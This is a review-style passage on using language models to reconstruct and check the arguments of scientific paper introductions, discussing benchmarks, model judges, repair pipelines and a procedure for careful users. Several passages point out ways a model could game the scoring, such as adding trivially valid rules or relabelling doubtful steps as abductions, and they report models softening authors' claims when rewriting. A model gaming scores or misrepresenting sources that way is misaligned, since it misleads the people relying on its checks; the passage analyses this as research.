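Most statements in the seawater tree that connect one fact to another have the source (0, 0, 0), meaning the model wrote them. This is unavoidable because arguments leave many premises unstated. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), a reconstructed argument has about eight premises, and on average 41% of them are implicit. That paper covers newspaper columns, debate texts and arguments written by models, so the figure for scientific introductions could be quite different. Pirozelli and colleagues note that people leave out some premises because they seem obvious, and others because they would rather not have them examined. A critical reader especially wants to find the second kind.

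Models produce missing premises easily. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) describes prompting DeepSeek v3.2 for one, two or three statements that connect a premise to a claim. The researchers used the same method to produce unhelpful statements, which leave the claim unsupported or contradict it. Since a model can write premises for either outcome, we can't assume that the ones it writes are those an author had in mind.

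It is also possible to make any step valid by adding a rule that says "if the premise is true, so is the conclusion". Take the seaweed version of the wheat introduction:

- *Rule (added):* If resistance genes last longer in seaweed, they last longer in wheat.
- *Case:* Resistance genes last longer in seaweed.
- *Conclusion:* Resistance genes last longer in wheat.

This deduction is valid, so a judge who considers only whether the conclusion follows should accept it. The absurdity is now in the rule, which can be useful because readers have a specific sentence to disagree with. But the step gets full marks on Reasoning Edge Accuracy, so a model could score well by writing a rule like this for every gap.

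*ReviewScore* (2025), a system for finding misinformed criticisms in peer reviews, checks separately whether a reconstructed argument is valid and whether it is faithful to the review. A model reconstructs the reviewer's argument and translates it into formal logic, and a conventional program called a SAT solver determines whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, or if the argument is circular, the model tries again. Another stage checks that the premises match what the reviewer meant, and human annotators evaluated the results for faithfulness. The researchers also mention that the reconstructions often contain trivially true conditional premises, included only to make the argument valid.

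The method works because it rebuilds every argument as a deduction. A solver can't confirm that an explanation is the best one available, so the method doesn't transfer directly to inductive or abductive steps.

Another option is to mark a missing premise without filling it in. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes graphs of the reasoning that models write while solving puzzles. When a step needs a premise that isn't in the text, the program inserts an empty placeholder. Placeholders seem a sensible default for introductions too. The reader would see that the step from rice to wheat needs a premise, and could decide how strong a premise it is fair to attribute to the authors.

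### How far to trust the scores

The three models that judge which steps are correct are also among the models being evaluated. The main text lists the judges as o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the appendix lists GPT-4o instead of Claude. On either list, the judges include the models in the top three places for accuracy, which could mean that models rate reasoning like their own more highly.

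The results for well-formed steps, the only ones the judges see, don't show much favouritism. Grok 3 isn't on either list and did best on all three kinds of inference, while o3 was near the bottom on two of them. A subtler bias could still exist, and a panel of models that weren't being tested would have avoided this concern.

o3's role in measuring coverage raises a similar concern. If o3 misreads a paper's core idea, a tree that gets it right receives a lower coverage score. o3 doesn't appear to have gained much from this role, since Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 both had higher coverage. But Li and colleagues don't report a human check of the concept lists.

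The prompt also encourages long chains with the line "the more nodes there are, the higher the score will be", but each extra step that fails lowers accuracy. Grok 4 may have followed this instruction most closely. It produced 20.1 steps per paper, far more than any other model. It had as many accepted steps as o3, but its accuracy was 13 points lower.

To check the panel, people judged a sample of steps, and the panel's verdicts matched theirs more than 88% of the time. The sample covered all three kinds of inference and included both unanimous and split votes. Split votes are presumably harder, so if the sample contained more of them than usual, agreement on ordinary steps could be higher. But Li and colleagues don't state how many steps the people judged or how often they agreed with one another.

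A 12% error rate in the panel's judgments would make good models look worse than they are. If the panel misjudges valid and invalid steps at the same rate, a model whose well-formed steps are 90% valid would score about 80%. The effect is smaller for a model near 50%, because the errors roughly cancel out.

Studies of other model judges give mixed results. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used a small Llama model to classify 95 links in model-written reasoning, for example as inference, background or repetition. Its labels matched the reference labels, which combined those of two people and a Claude model, on 85.3% of links. The two people matched each other on 84.2%. This is encouraging for labelling the type of a step, but judging whether the step is valid is a different task.

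*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) studies a task closer to judging quality. Three models rated how thoroughly each step of a legal analysis had been carried out, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the consensus of three people (0.16 to 0.33). Chance-corrected agreement among the people was also low, at 0.09, although 87% of their ratings were within a point of each other. The researchers attribute the low agreement to the narrow range of the scores, which lowers any statistic of this kind.

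Model judges may also be swayed by how believable a statement is. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which models, like people, reasoned less accurately when the content was hard to believe. Published introductions consist mostly of believable statements, so a judge could easily accept a conclusion because it seems true, even when it doesn't follow from the premises.

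The judges seem to be stricter with deductive steps than with abductive ones. For nine of the ten models, they accepted a higher share of the abductive steps. This is reasonable if they required a deduction to be certain and an abduction only to be plausible. It also means that a model could improve its score by labelling doubtful steps as abductions.

The biggest limitation is that Li and colleagues report no tree made by a person and no score for a person doing the task, so we don't know whether 41.4% is far below what a scientist would achieve. Human agreement on simple support and attack links in Sci-Arg was at most 47%, and two people who also had to supply implicit premises and name the type of each inference would probably agree even less. The human check of the panel doesn't provide a baseline, because it covered whether single steps were valid, not whether a tree captured the paper's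 argument.

### Newer models and automatic repair

The ten models date from 2024 and 2025. *PEARL* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark on five newer models. Two of its researchers had also worked on ARCHE. The first column of scores is for trees after a structural repair similar to the original one, and the second is for trees after a much longer repair.

| Model | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
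|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.1% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.9% | 91.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 27.7% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.9% | 88.6% |
| Average | 33.9% | 90.6% |

Before the longer repair, the five newer models scored only slightly higher than the original ten, which averaged 28.3% and reached 41.4% at best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison is loose because the judges may have differed. Coverage seems to have improved more. GPT-5.2 scored 96% on a similar measure, compared with 69.7% for the best of the original ten. The five newer models have since been superseded, and there seem to be no published ARCHE scores for the strongest models of late 2026.

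The repair process works as follows:

1. A program recovers whatever graph the model's answer contains, even if the notation is faulty, and corrects labels, duplicates and stray links without adding new content.
2. Judges vote on each step.
3. The system keeps the steps that the judges accepted. It repairs the others, using the judges' verdicts, and rebuilds the root so that it expresses the paper's main claim.
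4. The judges vote again on everything that changed. If a step still fails, the system may try again or remove it.

None of the 350 trees had perfect scores on both measures before this process, and 300 did afterwards. In 31 of the 50 failures, the original tree had nothing reliable enough to build on.

The gain is weaker evidence of better reasoning than it looks, because the system repairs each tree according to its judges' verdicts and the same procedure then produces the final score. Such repairs should raise the score and may well improve the trees, but a fair test would use different judges or people. Su and colleagues ran one separate check with MiniCheck, which compares each statement in a tree with its supposed source sentence. It found support for 58.4% of statements before the repair and 55.7% after. They caution that the two sets of trees contain different statements, so the small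 drop may mean nothing. But there is no sign that the repair made the trees more faithful to the papers.

The results weaken the claim that malformed steps show the limits of what models can express. A program that applies the rules can remove many of the malformed parts, and including one would be the sensible way to use such a scheme.

### Training a model to draw the graph

*LECTOR* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same six labels and pairing rule, but to write introductions. Three of the researchers had also worked on ARCHE. Their model draws a reasoning graph from a paper's methods, results and discussion, then writes a new introduction from the graph without seeing the original. The team collected 10,200 papers from *Nature Communications* and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding both the graph and the writing.

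They score a graph by averaging its edge accuracy and its coverage, with a larger Qwen model as the judge.

| Model | Graph quality |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained on graphs only | 0.943 |
| LECTOR (Qwen3-4B, trained on graphs and writing) | 0.745 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.707 |
| o3 | 0.690 |
| Grok 4 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.478 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.357 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.123 |

LECTOR ranks the models very differently from ARCHE. The same average, calculated from ARCHE's results, is 0.48 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. In LECTOR's results, o3 scores almost twice as high as Gemini, and an untrained model with 4 billion parameters also beats Gemini. Such a small model is unlikely to reason better than Gemini, so the score probably depends heavily on how a model happens to handle the format, or on what the judge accepts. The accuracy checks also differ, as LECTOR's judge checks each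 link separately and ARCHE's checks a whole pair of premises.

The trained models show that even a small model can learn the format. As with the repaired trees, though, the score of 0.943 comes from the same measure used in training. It could reflect better reasoning, safer steps, or output tailored to the judge's scoring.

Xiao and colleagues asked eight specialists to rate introductions for 20 papers. The specialists gave LECTOR's introductions 4.05 out of 5 for logical coherence, compared with 2.51 for the untrained model's and 3.74 for the published originals. They rated the writing, not the graphs, so the scores are only indirect evidence that the graphs are sound. The researchers also could not compare their graphs with correct ones because, as they point out, no such reference graphs exist.

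LECTOR doesn't recover the argument of an existing introduction. A graph drawn from the body of the wheat paper could contain the defence of sentence (6) that the introduction lacks, but it might omit the authors' case for doing the study, which they make mainly in the introduction.

### Graphs without inference types

The three kinds of inference are optional. *Large Knowledge Model* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts reasoning graphs from full papers and holds about 1.4 billion claims. Each inference has any number of premises, one conclusion, a note of the method, and an ordered list of steps that explain how the authors got from the premises to the conclusion. The system also marks weak points in the argument. In the graph for "Attention Is All You Need", four premises lead to the design of the transformer, and one marked weak point is that the translation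 results come from single runs.

With this format, D and H in the seawater tree would be well formed. H would still lack a premise, but the graph would show three reasons and a conclusion, as introductions usually do. However, the format doesn't require the model to mark whether a step is meant to be certain or only plausible.

Huang and colleagues audited 3,904 items extracted from 100 papers. A model compared each item with its source paper, and specialists reviewed the ones it flagged. They confirmed that 0.97% of the items, or about 38, weren't faithful to the text. Typical errors attached a correct number to the wrong thing or reversed the direction of an effect. The true error rate is probably somewhat higher, because nobody reviewed the items the model hadn't flagged.

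This is much better than any of the ARCHE scores, but the audit measures something different. An extracted item passes if it matches what the paper says, even if the paper's reasoning is poor, so a faithful graph of the seaweed introduction would pass with no errors.

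## Using an extracted argument to check a paper's reasoning

Someone who uses an extracted argument to check a paper has to determine whether the extraction matches the text, whether the premises are true, and whether the conclusion follows from them. Any one of these can be true without the others.

The wheat paper's introduction implies that gene G protects wheat from the fungus, and the only evidence it gives is that the plants stayed healthy for five seasons (sentence 6). Each of the three possible extractions in the table fails on a different question.

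| What the model extracts | Matches the text? | Premises true? | Conclusion follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6) as the only reason to believe that gene G protects wheat | Yes | Suppose so | No, the fungus may never have reached the field |
| (6), plus "unmodified wheat beside it fell ill" | No | The introduction doesn't show | Yes, fairly strongly |
| (4) as the reason for calling the experiment the first of its kind, when another group has already run it | Yes | No | Yes |

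A model that extracts only (6) has represented a weak argument accurately. If it adds the sentence about unmodified wheat, readers will think the authors ran a controlled trial, and the argument will look sound.

### When the model repairs the argument

Models add convenient premises partly because researchers ask for them. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) tell a model whether a claim follows from a premise or contradicts it, and the model then writes one or six statements that explain why. This suits their purpose of spelling out relations that human annotators have already identified. A checker doesn't know in advance whether the claim follows, and a model could add a premise about a control group or one about five seasons without any fungus, depending on which answer it was given.

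*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* measures how much repairing an argument can distort it. The researchers ran the *ReviewScore* system, which rebuilds every argument as a deduction, on a more varied collection of arguments. Every reconstruction was valid, but the system turned 80.6% of the inductive arguments into deductions that misrepresented them, and it mishandled 81.6% of the informal fallacies, such as generalizing from a single case. It also often misrepresented premises, for example by turning a claim about one thing into a claim about all things of its kind. The percentages are approximate because GPT-5.2 did the counting.

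The same system had done well on peer reviews, where human annotators rated its faithfulness at 4.5 out of 5. The later researchers think it suits reviews because their arguments are mostly deductive. Arguments in introductions often aren't deductive, so a solver finding one valid is poor evidence that the authors reasoned well. The researchers' remedy is to have the model look for fallacies before it reconstructs the argument, and then to test separately whether the premises are accurate, complete and necessary.

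### How errors compound

Suppose a conclusion depends on five steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of getting all five right. At 40% per step, close to the best score in the original ARCHE test, the chance is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A 90% chance of getting all five right would require about 98% accuracy on each.

Real errors are correlated. A model that misreads "them" in sentence (4) may get every step that uses (4) wrong, and every step is harder to extract from a badly written introduction. This clustering raises the share of chains that are entirely right, because the same number of errors falls in fewer chains. At 90% accuracy, 100 five-step chains contain 50 wrong steps. That leaves 90 chains entirely right if the errors fill ten chains, but only 50 if each error is in a different chain. So the share is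 between 50% and 90%, and clustering probably puts it above the 59% expected if errors were independent. At 40% accuracy, the share can be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

The calculation applies only to steps the conclusion needs. In Reader A's graph of the wheat introduction, four separate reasons support the experiment, so one wrong link still leaves three. Many published accuracy scores for individual stages come from tests that supplied correct input, such as claims that people had already marked. A user who runs every stage automatically has to multiply those scores, because none of them measures the whole process.

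### Checking the premises

Models seem to judge an argument better when they judge its premises one at a time. For *ReviewScore*, 15 graduate students rated the truth of 1,748 premises from criticisms in peer reviews. Eight models agreed with the students significantly better when judging premises separately than when judging a whole criticism at once. Agreement was still only moderate, with a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4. One false premise makes an argument unsound, so misjudging a single premise can reverse the verdict on the whole argument.

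Many premises about a paper's own results depend on a table or figure. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can check such claims, using 180 papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine. Annotators found sentences that a table or figure supports, then edited the table or figure so that it no longer supported them. In a chart of infection rates, for example, they might swap the labels "gene G" and "unmodified wheat". Because the claim keeps its original wording, a model can't guess the answer from a word such as "not". Pair accuracy counts a claim only if the model accepts the original evidence and rejects the altered version, so random guessing would score 25%.

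Fourteen teams entered a shared task on this collection, which Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task*.

| System | Used both versions of the evidence? | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top two systems, test set | Yes | 98.1% |
| Best system that judged each version alone, test set | No | 73.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, development set | No | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, development set | No | 70.2% |

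The 98.1% result is irrelevant to checking a real paper because the top systems compared the two versions of each table or figure, and a reader has only one. The organizers acknowledge that they overlooked this shortcut.

The 73.8% is better than it looks, because both judgements in a pair must be right. That system was right on 86.5% of single items, and two independent judgements at that rate would both be right 75% of the time. People who tried 80 items scored an F1 of about 88 on tables and 90 on figures, which would give a pair accuracy of roughly 80% if their errors were also independent. The best systems may therefore be fairly close to people on this task, although the human sample was small. Ho and colleagues add that people can easily spot most of the altered evidence, and that nobody knows how common such mismatches are in real papers.

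Splitting a claim into parts doesn't guarantee a better result, because each extra part is another chance to make a mistake. *SciLens* (Wang, 2026) accepts a claim only if the table or figure supports every central part of it, and reached a pair accuracy of 63.1% on the development set. OpenAI's older o4-mini had scored 68.2% with an ordinary prompt, but on an earlier version of that set, so the two scores are only loosely comparable.

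### Checking the inference

Models can be good at finding invalid steps in mathematics. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), the tool found 89.7% of 29 known errors in equations and proofs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone found more than half. The argument of an introduction is harder to judge because its steps are usually only plausible.

Models may also overlook errors unless asked to look for them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that two older models found 12.1% of the errors in a set of manuscripts when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when asked to verify the content.

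A correct verdict doesn't show that a model followed the reasoning. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave models 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresents a real study it cites. The table shows how often each model called the claims incorrect.

| Model | With the full study | Without the study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.4% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.6% | 76.6% |

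All three models did better without the evidence, though the prompts also differed. The models may have memorized the published fact-checks, or they may have tended to label such claims incorrect. The test can't separate these explanations because it contains no true claims, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would score 100%.

When GPT-5 did read the study, its reasoning matched the human expert's for only 32.1% of the claims. Much of the rest was still valid, since validation accepted about 82% of its separate lines of reasoning. A checker should therefore ask for the reasoning as well as the verdict, because a model asked only for a verdict on gene G might answer from its general knowledge of resistance genes rather than from the wheat paper. The checker shouldn't reject the reasoning merely because an expert argued differently.

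### What an introduction can't show

Extracting an argument from the introduction alone can't reveal whether the paper's results support its claims, because most of the evidence is elsewhere in the paper. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral students compare 58 claims from peer-reviewed computer science papers with the full text. Both judged at least 20 of the claims to be overstated or contradicted by the paper's own results. This rate isn't typical, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had retracted 46 of the claims while revising the paragraphs containing them.

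Even a summary of the whole paper may not be enough for a model to judge the paper's claims reliably. The same researchers had a model judge claims against a sheet of facts extracted from each paper's methods and results. The model labelled 12 of 40 sampled claims as overstated, and two other students agreed with none of those labels.

Overstatement is also harder to find than a wrong number. *ScientistCrew* (2026) reports that a hand check of five AI-written papers found only one wrong number out of 618. Most of the remaining errors were claims that covered more methods or settings than the study had tested. The wheat authors would make the same mistake if they had planted one variety in one region and wrote about wheat in general.

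An introduction also can't show which studies its authors left out. If three trials had found that resistance genes fail quickly in rice, sentence (3) would read the same and its citation would still be accurate. Greenberg's study of citation chains found that authors mostly cited work that supported a claim and neglected work that weakened it. In the false health claims that Ghafoor and colleagues examined, leaving out relevant evidence was one of the three most common faults, along with oversimplified causes and hasty generalization. Those claims come from public debate, so they don't show how often scientists do the same. To find a missing study, a checker has to search the literature independently of the paper's reference list.

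The stated motive may not be what led to the discovery either. The wheat researchers could have inserted gene G to help the plants survive drought, noticed that they stayed healthy, and written about the fungus afterwards. A coherent argument is no evidence against this, because in the LECTOR study, a model wrote introductions from the other sections alone, and specialists rated them as more coherent than the published ones.

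A motive invented after the results are known can still be a good reason for a study, but when it was invented affects how strongly the results support the paper's claim. Suppose the authors had tried 20 useless genes, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing to work by luck. The chance of at least one appearing to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the introduction mentioned only gene G, readers wouldn't learn about the other 19 from it. Lab records or a plan registered before the experiment could reveal them.

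### Whether readers act on what they see

Showing readers the claims and evidence helps only if they use them. *PaperTrail* tested this with 26 researchers from NASA. The system uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to list the claims in a set of papers and in a model's answer about those papers, and matches the two lists. Readers can see which claims in the answer have a match, what evidence the papers give, and which relevant claims the answer leaves out. The study compared this system with a simpler interface that showed only the source passage behind each sentence of the answer.

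Each participant used one interface to edit a model's 300-word synthesis of four papers on Mars exploration, and the other to edit a model's defence of one of those papers against likely criticism. They had about 20 minutes for each task.

| Average result | Simpler interface | *PaperTrail* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Similarity of final text to the model's draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
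| Confidence in own edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

Participants trusted the model less with *PaperTrail* than with the simpler interface, but they didn't edit its text more. With the simpler interface, people who trusted the model less tended to make more changes (trust and similarity to the draft had a correlation of 0.57). With *PaperTrail*, the correlation was only 0.06. More than half the participants mentioned lack of time, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a question. Some also found the screen cluttered.

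With only 26 people, the study could easily have missed a modest change in behaviour. It also measured how much text people changed, not whether they removed errors, so it can't show whether their extra caution was justified. Still, it suggests that a checking tool should give people specific steps to check and enough time to check them.

### A procedure for a careful user

Researchers have tested parts of the following procedure, but apparently not the whole.

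1. **Fix the scheme before running a model.** Decide what counts as a claim, how much text each label covers, and which relations to record. Otherwise, two extractions may differ only in their definitions, and the user may be tempted to choose the more convenient one. This takes a few hours and some trial papers. The training rounds for Sci-Arg showed that better guidelines and practice help people agree, and defining the labels also helped models classify citations.

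2. **Require a verbatim source for each statement taken from the paper.** Models can change the strength of a claim when they rewrite it. When Liao and colleagues asked for paragraphs that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%. Asking for scientific accuracy also made models add unsupported qualifications, so a prompt to check an argument may well do the same. The cost is that quotations can be awkward and may need context. Source links have done well in one test by their developers. Tan, Li and Gahegan (2026), in *SciTrue*, found the cited sentence or an equivalent in the source for 96.7% of their system's attributions, compared with 74.8% for a version of GPT-4o that searches the web.

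3. **Mark every premise that the model adds.** This stops readers from attributing a convenient premise to the authors. It costs little to do, but someone then has to decide whether each premise is fair. There seems to be no test of whether the marks improve readers' judgement.

4. **Run two models from different developers and compare the results.** Disagreements show a person where to look, at roughly twice the computing cost. This has worked for labelling rhetorical moves. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the overlap is greater among accurate models and among those from the same developer. A vote can even do harm. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

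5. **Have a person check a random sample and every step that the conclusion depends on.** The sample gives an estimate of the overall error rate, while a single error in an essential step can overturn the result. Essential steps include any keystone citations. This is the most expensive measure, because it takes time and often a specialist. Human checks have improved move labels, but nobody seems to have tested this particular division of work on whole arguments.

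6. **Report the error rate and the size of the sample.** If a person checks 60 random steps and finds no errors, the true rate could still be about 5%. The report should cover both false items and missed ones, which require different tests. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a design for a program that looks for mistakes in AI papers: people review 316 problems that the program flagged, and the researchers plant 90 mistakes to see how many it finds. Planting errors takes work, and *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which used 100 of them, cautions that they may not resemble the errors in real papers.
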